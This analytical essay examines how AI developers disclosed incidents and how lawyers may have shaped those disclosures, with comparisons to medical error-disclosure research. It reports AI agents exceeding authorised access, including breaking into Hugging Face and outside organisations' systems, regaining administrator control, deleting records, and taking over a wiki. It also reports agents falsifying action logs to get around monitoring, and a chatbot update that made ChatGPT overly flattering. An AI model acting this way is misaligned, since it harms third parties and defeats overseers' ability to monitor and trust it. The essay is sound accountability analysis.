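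OpenAI's July assurance covered only the attack on Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on another internal model had regained administrator access to part of its own systems on 19 July. That model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI then planned to release next, but OpenAI stressed that it was a distinct model with different final training and was not meant for release either. The July assurance therefore remained literally true, though customers waiting for Astra would still have wanted to know that a related model was involved. OpenAI may not yet have worked out which model was responsible when it wrote the update.

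OpenAI also wrote on 28 July that it had deactivated the prototype. According to its August account, it shut down another version from the same model family the next day. The July statement may have been accurate, since it referred only to the prototype. But the company's knowledge of its own systems was still changing from day to day, which illustrates why counsel distrust early reassurances.

### Who investigated, and on whose terms

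OpenAI named its outside investigators on 29 July. Since early in the response, CrowdStrike, a security firm, had been helping OpenAI check its understanding of what the models did. In the introduction to its August report, OpenAI wrote that CrowdStrike and other advisers helped "validate key findings" and identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. Later in the report, it listed CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel" and described these experts and its outside lawyers as key partners in the response.

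This is the clearest documented evidence of counsel's role in the case. The two descriptions would also matter if a plaintiff demanded CrowdStrike's working papers and OpenAI claimed privilege. OpenAI would cite the passage about assisting counsel, while the plaintiff would cite the introduction, because improving a company's technology and procedures is ordinary business. OpenAI may have given CrowdStrike two separate assignments, as law firms now recommend, but it hasn't said so. OpenAI published its own report, in which it could rely on CrowdStrike's checking without showing CrowdStrike's analysis.

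METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked on different terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set these out in detail:

- The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was two days at the end of July, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August when they pointed out gaps in their data.
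- OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July.
- They agreed seven questions with OpenAI. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post about such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.
- They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.
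- They could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public.

The investigators say that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The noted redactions include some context about how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. The stated reason was intellectual property. Nothing in their account suggests that lawyers asked for redactions to limit liability, though lawyers also work to protect trade secrets.

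The main reason not to treat this as a full independent investigation is its scope. All seven questions concern the agents and the test. None covers which employees knew about the early alerts, why they let the tests continue or whether OpenAI's response was adequate, and the agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The 27 June alert falls within the permitted dates, but none of the questions covers the decision that followed it. These limits are close to what a lawyer defending OpenAI against a negligence claim would want. However, METR studies how models behave, and its earlier proposal shows that it wanted to ask most of these questions anyway.

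The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, also disclosed a pressure on themselves that readers would not otherwise have known about. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting researchers in, and wrote that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it, but stood by their conclusions. Any criticism they softened themselves would have left counsel less to redact.

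The report by Wijk and colleagues was still valuable, partly because it differs in substance from OpenAI's. OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and OpenAI gave this goal much more weight in its August post than in its July statement. The change helps neither side much in court, and new evidence is enough to explain it.

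A second difference matters more legally. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to falsify the record of an agent's actions, but that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small tests. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs. But California's reporting law covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, so counsel would care a great deal about this wording. The two reports came out on the same day, and the outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's.

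### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI's Black Hat talk in August had already disclosed more than the July statements. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI said in the talk that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems had continued after 13 July. The August report also described the alerts and how staff responded to them.

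OpenAI also conceded in August that it might have acted sooner. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post the same day that they "should have". The difference matters a lot in a negligence case, because "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" comes close to admitting that a careful company would have made one. Both statements begin by mentioning the benefit of hindsight, which helps OpenAI because a court asks what was reasonable at the time.

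A lawyer may have weakened the verb in the formal report and either missed the post or failed to get it changed. Or two writers may have drafted the sentences separately. If counsel did make the change, it achieved little, because a plaintiff will quote the post.

Other parts of the August documents read as if people with different aims had written them. OpenAI said in the report that it designed its controls "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time", which is almost exactly how a defendant would argue that it took reasonable care. It also kept a heading saying it had run such tests "in a secure environment". But in the post it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had contributed to it.

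In both documents OpenAI wrote that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". In the post, it acknowledged that it was already using such monitors elsewhere before the attack but had not run them on these tests. The evidence rule on later fixes may keep a jury from hearing that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, but it is much less likely to cover a statement that OpenAI already had this kind of tool and had not used it. A cautious lawyer would have fought hard to remove that admission, so either nobody cautious reviewed it or the executives decided that sharing the lesson was worth the legal risk.

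OpenAI also published extracts from the agents' reasoning. In one, an agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the agents had "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems. The extract is strong material for that allegation, although a court may well decide that a model's logged reasoning is not evidence of knowledge in the legal sense.

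OpenAI deserves credit for these disclosures, because no clearly applicable law required it to publish the report and outsiders would have struggled to discover that agents had taken administrator control of one of its research clusters. The timing also suggests that legal threats do not always silence developers. The fifteen attorneys general demanded on 3 August that OpenAI preserve its records, and Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. Two days later, OpenAI published far more than it had before these demands. However, it had promised the report in July, and counsel may have reasoned that the states would get the facts anyway.

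### From "a small number of cases" to more than 100 notices

OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it had been finding "a small number of cases" in which its models used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. It counted four accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident, plus "a few" from other tests. It said it had so far found nothing else of comparable severity or scale.

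Outsiders made the first large addition to OpenAI's account on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

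A lack of facts therefore can't explain OpenAI's silence about the wiki. OpenAI had limited the August report to lessons from the Hugging Face incident, and within that scope, leaving out the wiki did not make the report inaccurate. But Nolan describes the two episodes as closely parallel, and OpenAI had presented the Hugging Face attack in the report as the first known case of its kind. Readers needed to know about the wiki to judge how unusual the attack was. Counsel may have advised the narrow scope. Staff may also have regarded thousands of odd posts on an abandoned website as spam that didn't need announcing.

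More sites turned up within days. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had found nearly 30 agent edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and that agents had requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. On 1 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified more than 100 organisations (Reuters, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026). The figure covered notices sent by 26 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). Four Australian government bodies were among the recipients (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*).

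It is tempting to set "a small number" beside "more than 100" and conclude that OpenAI lied in July, but the figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| "A small number of cases" (July) | Times that models used exposed credentials to enter accounts | OpenAI's public update |
| More than 100 (October) | Organisations notified of "misaligned agent activity" | OpenAI's public statement |
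| More than 80 (November) | Losses of control over agents during testing | California's description of what OpenAI told it |

An organisation could receive a notice because agents had overused its website without logging in to anything. One loss of control could also affect several organisations, as the Hugging Face attack did. The July update could therefore have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, especially since the review it described was still going on.

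New facts probably explain most of the growth. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had warned that the work could take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). In October, OpenAI still called the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it had found, so its July claim about severity has held up on its own evidence. But "a small number" was a judgement OpenAI made near the start of the search. Stating how many accounts it had found so far would have been just as easy and much harder to attack later.

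In October, OpenAI conceded that some models had gone online for purposes it had not intended, and that some, "in retrospect, did not have the ideal restrictions applied". The phrase leaves out who failed to apply the restrictions, and "ideal" suggests that the existing ones were adequate. It reads as if a lawyer wrote it, though a press officer could have. OpenAI still took a legal risk by sending the notices, because it was telling possible plaintiffs that its agents had been on their systems. Three days after the announcement, *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) linked the company's growing legal exposure to these incidents.

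The figure of 80 needs the most care because OpenAI gave it to California's lawyers in an investigation, and the public has only their paraphrase. "Lost control" may be the state's phrase for something that OpenAI described more mildly, and the state has not said how serious the incidents were.

### How the states used OpenAI's words

In their August letter, the fifteen attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve everything about "cases where [any] models identified and used publicly exposed credentials". They took this wording from OpenAI but left out the words just before it, "a small number of", which were meant to reassure.

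The Alabama Attorney General addressed the subpoena to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang. It requires OpenAI to list each document it withholds or redacts as privileged, with the date, a brief description, the legal basis, and the names and titles of the author and recipients. The list would not reveal any legal advice, but if it included drafts of the 21 July statement, it would show how many drafts there were, whether lawyers received them and when lawyers joined the exchange.

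California sued on 16 November. Several allegations in the introduction to its complaint closely match things OpenAI had already published, though the state does not give a source for each allegation there.

| What OpenAI had published | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran hacking tests without its production safeguards | It "deliberately omits or removes" protections during testing |
| Staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July | It missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped |
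| Agents gained administrator access to its research systems | Its agents compromised its own critical systems |
| It was still finding activity on other organisations' sites | The known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" |

California added the claim that OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI had presented the missing safeguards as a normal part of measuring what a model can do, and the early signs as clear only in hindsight. California alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and calls OpenAI's statements about it "self-serving". No court has ruled on these allegations.

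Even if OpenAI had published less, as a lawyer reading the table might advise, the state would probably have learned the main facts through its subpoena power. A shorter report in August also would not have removed the earlier safety assurances behind the state's deception claims.

California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says OpenAI answered the subpoenas largely with public material and added redacted messages that gave only "high-level descriptions" of selected incidents. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively, and points to the two August reports and its notices to affected organisations.

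Both accounts could be largely right. Companies often negotiate for months over how much a subpoena covers, and the complaint gives only the state's side of that negotiation. But OpenAI's reply is mostly about the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had detected and was publishing its own findings on. The state's complaint about the subpoenas concerns the other incidents, and only OpenAI has the logs for most of those.

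## How do other AI incident disclosures compare?

In July 2026 Anthropic, like OpenAI, had logs of incidents that outsiders could not check. Its models had broken into three organisations' systems, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic published an account within a week. Other disclosures by AI developers have been slower or vaguer, or came only after a journalist had learned of the incident, and in two of those cases people had died.

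### Anthropic searches its own tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for models that had reached the internet. It stopped all such tests the same day, and by 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July, while still trying to reach one of them. These dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

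The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about them for three months, so the delay reflects poor monitoring rather than legal caution. Anthropic told the public six days after it found out.

Under a simple model that compares the consequences of silence and disclosure, Anthropic had good reason to say nothing, because the facts seemed unlikely to come out. But Anthropic may have thought the facts were more likely to emerge than they seemed. Notifying three companies creates three possible sources for a reporter, and OpenAI's disclosure had given people a reason to ask whether other developers had the same problem. Fortune treated the two disclosures as a pair.

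Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC (Anthropic, 2026). Securities lawyers would want known break-ins disclosed before the sale, so legal advice may have favoured disclosure, but no public record shows that it did. Anthropic's safety staff may simply have wanted other developers to run the same search, which the company encouraged them to do.

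Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests. Both companies thought internet access was closed, but it was open. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This careful wording commits it to making repairs without conceding that it was at fault. Lawyers would approve of that wording, but engineers also write this way, and Anthropic cited the custom of the "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for causes without assigning blame.

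Later wording was legally riskier for Anthropic. In July, the company wrote that better checks by both it and Irregular "could have prevented these incidents". On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it conceded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" when it needed several. It also wrote that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks, and that such flaws may have contributed to the incidents. A plaintiff arguing negligence could use all of these statements, so if lawyers were trying to make each post legally safer than the last, they did not succeed.

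### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as mainly an operational failure. Its models had been told they had no internet access, so they assumed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic also listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, all favourable to Anthropic.

By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming the models' behaviour as well as the test setup. In September, it reported that it had replayed parts of the records with the evidence changed, and found that one model, Claude Mythos 5, kept taking harmful actions even when there were clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The company concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had acted recklessly. It wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims" in July about what the models believed,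 and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly.

New evidence explains most of this change. But the first explanation was also more comfortable for a company that sells the models, and it was the one most journalists had in July. Errors like this lead lawyers to recommend saying less at first. Anthropic could have published just as quickly without giving its view of what the models believed.

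Anthropic also changed its description of the damage, though less prominently. In July, it wrote that the model in the most serious incident had "obtained access to" a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In its September summary of the same incident, it said the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July wording did not rule this out, but most readers would have assumed that the model had only viewed the data. Anthropic may have discovered the deletion later, since it had only six days to study the records. It may also have told the affected company privately.

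The September account added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which CBS News also reported in *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. The July search had missed a set of test records, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else of similar or worse severity. Anthropic's 31 August post did not mention the fourth incident, possibly because the company had not yet recognised it.

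Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR could see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. These terms were much broader than METR's terms at OpenAI. A litigator who only wanted to limit the evidence would have opposed Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic was not always the first to disclose an incident, or quick to do so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. The Philadelphia police heard about Claude's false homicide tip 81 days after it arrived, although the date Anthropic learned of it is not public.

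### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had isolated him from people who loved him and coached him towards his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the suit the first of its kind against the company.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about users in distress, the same day. The post does not name Adam or mention the lawsuit. It refers to "recent heartbreaking cases", which OpenAI gave as its reason for publishing earlier than planned.

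In the post, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. OpenAI also wrote that its filters had sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

The words that introduce the admission, "We have learned over time", are probably the most useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. They show that OpenAI knew of the weakness before that day, so the lawyer can ask how long it had known. A lawyer editing the statement line by line for OpenAI would probably have cut them. OpenAI did leave out when it learned of the weakness, how often the safeguards failed, and whether they failed Adam.

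Some of the post probably wasn't a reply to the lawsuit, though it looks like one. OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention", which reads like a defence against the claim that ChatGPT drew Adam in. But OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) had included almost the same sentence three weeks before the suit.

OpenAI filed its answer to the complaint on 25 November. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes a passage that lists "misuse", "unauthorized use" and "unforeseeable use" of the product as possible causes of his death.

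Lawyers write court filings like OpenAI's, so counsel's role is documented here. But the defences listed may not reflect what anyone at OpenAI thought had happened. Defendants usually plead every defence they might want, because they can lose one by omitting it.

The filing is also in tension with the August post. OpenAI had already said that its chatbot might recommend help at first and then fail in a long conversation, so the count of 100 recommendations does little to answer the family's claim. The family can also ask how a failure could be unforeseeable if the company had learned about it over time.

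OpenAI explained its legal position in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day it filed its response in court. It wrote that it had to answer the allegations "because we are a defendant", that the family had quoted Adam's chats selectively, and that its response included "difficult facts" about his mental health. It gave the court the chat transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, disputes OpenAI's version. The Decoder reports that he and the family accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter.

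Privacy is a good reason to seal a dead teenager's conversations, but sealing them also left the public with OpenAI's count of helpful replies and no way to read the other replies. On 17 December, OpenAI added a note that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. The family had the strongest claim to privacy, and they wanted more published than OpenAI had released.

By February 2026 a California court had combined several such cases. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order in that proceeding, lists Raine alongside suits by other users and families. In August the judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Combining the cases makes it easier for each plaintiff to use what OpenAI says about another plaintiff's case. OpenAI asked readers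 to "reserve judgment" in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and called court processes "at times, opaque due to strict legal rules".

Neither of these later posts repeated the admission about long conversations. Legal caution could explain the omission, but both posts were partly or wholly about court cases, and OpenAI had no obligation to repeat itself. It also continued to publish uncomfortable numbers after being sued. In October 2025, two months after the Raines filed their suit, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

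### The account OpenAI had banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about violence but had not told the police.

The day after the shooting, a provincial official met OpenAI to discuss a possible Canadian office, in a meeting arranged weeks before. The following day, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The province said in a statement quoted by Global News that the company did not mention that it might have evidence about the killings. A careful lawyer could defend the omission, since evidence of a crime should go to the police rather than to a provincial official, but it meant that the province learned of the ban later.

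The public learned of the ban on about 20 February. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it. The Wall Street Journal also reported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, that about a dozen employees had discussed going to the police and that management had decided against it.

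Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government six days later. O'Leary (2026) explained that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered referring it to the police. They had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. She also disclosed that the killer had later used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public.

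O'Leary then wrote that under its current rules, OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police. That statement is unusually helpful to a plaintiff. The federal rule against using later fixes to prove fault covers only measures taken after the injury. O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", but the shooting had happened only 16 days earlier. If OpenAI had already loosened its criteria before the shooting, the federal rule would not cover the change, and the families could ask why nobody had reviewed old bans under the new standard. Either counsel missed this or the executives thought reassuring Canada's government was worth the risk.

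O'Leary left out what the killer had written to ChatGPT and any disagreement among the staff. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), lawsuits filed since then allege that OpenAI's investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled it.

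Both accounts could be accurate, because a threat can be credible without being imminent. But "we did not identify" suggests a shared judgement, which did not exist if the allegation is true. The allegation also matters for judging counsel's influence, because the plaintiffs blame the people who manage OpenAI's public image, rather than its lawyers, for stopping the company from calling the police.

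In an August 2025 post about users in distress, OpenAI said that it "may refer" imminent threats against others to the police. Two months earlier, it had decided not to refer this account. The statement was accurate, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known about that decision.

The dispute has since moved to the courts. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Global News reports 37 claims in all (*Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The Government of British Columbia (2026) has hired law firms in Vancouver and the US to look for ways to hold the company accountable.

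In September, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits in favour of courts in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia. That is true of the shooting, but the people who decided not to call the police worked for OpenAI. Canadian discovery is generally narrower than American, so a move would probably reduce what the families could learn about that decision. Many defendants' lawyers would file the same motion whatever the facts were.

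### A flattering chatbot, a hacked forum and Grok

OpenAI gave one of its frankest explanations in spring 2025, after an update made ChatGPT far too agreeable. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, recognised the problem by 27 April after users complained, and published a first post on 29 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the measured results looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

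OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update says that staff noticed a warning and managers overrode it, which is almost exactly what a negligence lawyer advises a company not to write. Nobody was known to have been hurt, and no one had sued over the update. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the release, so the update can't have caused his death, but the account still helps plaintiffs who say that OpenAI knew its model could be dangerously agreeable. The Decoder quotes an OpenAI developer who later described GPT-4o as "insufficiently aligned", which could also help them.

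The company was much less open about a break-in two years earlier. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported the break-in in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

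The forum breach was not a safety incident in the sense used here, because the intruder was a person. It is still a useful comparison because it involved the same company, nobody was injured, no lawsuit was pending, and the public heard nothing for more than a year. The executives' first reason also focuses on personal data, which makes it sound like a conclusion about breach-notification law. Lawyers may have supplied it, but an executive could have reached it without them.

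xAI's case was impossible to hide. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI said that day that it was removing the posts. On 12 July it apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. It published some of the instructions it considered responsible. It also stressed that the faulty code was separate from the underlying language model, which is useful to say when the model is also for sale. It did not say who had approved the update.

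### The cases side by side

The day counts below start on the date the developer says it recognised the problem, unless otherwise noted. The last column grades the evidence that lawyers shaped the disclosure.

| Case | Time to publication | Who spoke first | People hurt | Lawsuit pending | Cause given | Left out | Counsel's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's break-ins, July 2026 | 6 days | Anthropic | None known | None known | Test wrongly connected to the internet | Deleted records | Inferred |
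| Raine, August 2025 post | Unknown | Family and OpenAI, same day | One death | Filed that day | Safeguards weaken in long chats | Adam's case, and when OpenAI learned of the weakness | Inferred |
| Raine, November 2025 filing | 91 days after the suit | Family | One death | Yes | Misuse, among other defences | Transcripts, under seal | Documented |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | About 8 days after asking for a police contact | News reports, with OpenAI's confirmation | Eight deaths | None known | Threat did not meet the threshold | The chats and the staff's disagreement | Unknown |
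| Flattering update, 2025 | 2 days, or 5 for the full account | Users | None known | None known | User ratings distorted training | Effects on particular users | Unknown |
| Forum breach, 2023 | About 15 months after staff heard | The New York Times | None | None known | None published by OpenAI | Nearly everything | Unknown |
| Grok's posts, 2025 | Same day, or 4 for the full account | Users | No physical injuries | None known | Faulty update outside the model | Who approved it | Unknown |

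### Do injuries and lawsuits make developers less open?

Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, in the case of the update that made its model too flattering, gave the fullest explanations of what caused an incident. In all of these cases, nobody was known to be physically hurt and no lawsuit was known to be pending. After the deaths, OpenAI described its safeguards and policies in general but said little about what had gone wrong in the particular conversations. Cruise similarly kept silent about its robotaxi dragging an injured woman.

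Of these cases, the forum breach was kept most secret, though it involved neither an injury nor a lawsuit. OpenAI made damaging admissions in both cases involving deaths. Whether outsiders would have found out anyway explains some of the differences, since thousands of people saw Grok's posts and nobody outside OpenAI saw the forum breach. That doesn't explain why Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims had missed.

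These six incidents are too few and too different to establish cause. A reader might rank the forum breach as the least open, with Raine and Tumbler Ridge, the two cases involving deaths, just above it. Even if openness were unrelated to deaths, those two cases would both land in the bottom three one time in five. The ranking is also a matter of judgement, and it includes only incidents that became public.

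The cases involving deaths differ from the others in ways that have nothing to do with liability. Privacy means a developer can publish a dead user's conversations less freely than details of a training mistake. In the Tumbler Ridge case, police were also investigating. It is also much harder to explain why a person died than why a chatbot became too flattering, since engineers can rerun tests on a chatbot but can't repeat the events that led to a suicide.

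Comparing OpenAI's own statements about the same kind of harm avoids some of these problems. In August 2025 it described how its product could fail, and in November, as a defendant, it described how Adam had used the product and what else was happening in his life. The later account contained much less that another developer could use to prevent a similar death, though it wasn't shorter and probably contained more facts about Adam. OpenAI said it was responding because it was a defendant, which makes this the best evidence among these cases that a lawsuit changes what a company says. However, a blog post and a court filing serve different purposes, and OpenAI was entitled to answer the family's specific accusations.

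The grades for counsel's role are also skewed, because lawyers sign court filings but not blog posts, and their work becomes visible mainly after someone sues.

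## Does disclosing more bring more lawsuits?

Lawyers who advise a company to say little after an accident usually do so because they predict that admitting more will bring more lawsuits. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI developers, because too few of their incidents have led to lawsuits. Hospitals are easier to study because they handle thousands of injury claims, and some have spent 25 years telling patients about errors that lawyers would once have advised them not to disclose.

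Disclosing more could plausibly bring more lawsuits because most people injured by negligence never claim. MDedge, a medical news site, cites a Harvard study that found one malpractice claim for every 7.6 injuries caused by negligence. At that rate, 100 negligent injuries produce about 13 claims. Suppose a hospital tells all 100 patients what went wrong, and half of those 13 people decide not to claim because it was honest. If one in five of the other 87 now claims because they have learned that somebody was at fault, the hospital faces about 24 claims. An AI developer could face the same problem, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

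### Michigan's hospitals admit their errors

In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began investigating malpractice claims itself instead of sending them straight to defence lawyers. When it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. Otherwise it explained why it had found no error and defended the case, vigorously if necessary. By February 2003 it had linked this work to its safety programme, and employees' reports could start an investigation just as letters from patients' lawyers could.

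Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared 1,131 claims from before and after the change. In the table, the "after" period starts in February 2003 for the first three rows and in July 2001 for the last two.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
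| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

These are large improvements, but the study had no comparison hospital. Michigan had capped some malpractice damages in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the study's later years. The health system's own actuaries had expected its claim rate to stay level, and the actual rate was more than 25% below their forecast. A statewide trend is therefore less likely to explain the whole fall, though the forecast may have been wrong.

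The researchers also tried to count the lawsuits that disclosure had provoked, but could not do so reliably. Disclosure may therefore have prompted some patients to sue even as the total number of lawsuits fell.

Another result could worry patients, because a programme that saves a hospital money isn't necessarily fair to the patients the hospital injures. The health system paid about 32 claims a year under the programme, compared with 53 before, and it paid a smaller share of the claims it received. This could be because care improved or because patients wanted an honest answer more than money, but it could also be because staff did not disclose every error.

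The number of incidents reported to the hospitals' risk managers may be the most interesting figure for AI safety, because a duty to disclose might frighten an AI developer into keeping fewer logs. Reports rose from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008, although any report could now lead to an admission of fault. They had already been rising before the programme began, so disclosure may not have caused the increase, but it clearly didn't scare staff out of reporting.

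Richard Boothman, a co-author, was a lawyer for the health system. He had an interest in the programme looking good, but his part in it also shows that lawyers don't always advise silence.

### Why apology laws did worse

According to *Apology laws and malpractice liability* (Fields, Mello and Kachalia, 2020), 39 states have apology laws, which stop patients from using certain statements by a doctor as evidence in a malpractice case. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened", but a minority also protect an explanation or an admission of fault.

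McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested whether these laws reduce litigation. They used records from 2004 to 2011 from a national insurer that covered about 90% of the doctors in one specialty, which they agreed not to name. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, the laws made no substantial difference. For the others, the number of claims stayed about the same, but each claim was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit, and payouts more than doubled, according to a summary on Newswise.

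The researchers think the difference depends on what patients already know. A patient with a sponge left inside her knows the surgeon made a mistake, but one whose illness gets worse may blame bad luck until her doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology out of court, but she now knows it's worth asking a lawyer. Hugging Face was more like the surgical patient, because it had found the intruders itself. The organisations that hadn't noticed Anthropic's models were more like the patient whose illness got worse, so on this theory Anthropic took the greater legal risk by telling them.

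The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded who apologised. The researchers assumed that the laws led to more apologies, as Vanderbilt University (2017) noted in describing an early version of the work. If doctors ignored the laws, something else must have caused the rise in lawsuits. Earlier research by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu points partly the other way. They found that malpractice payments were 13% lower in states with apology laws, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. But they used a national database of only cases in which somebody paid, so they couldn't see the claims that failed.

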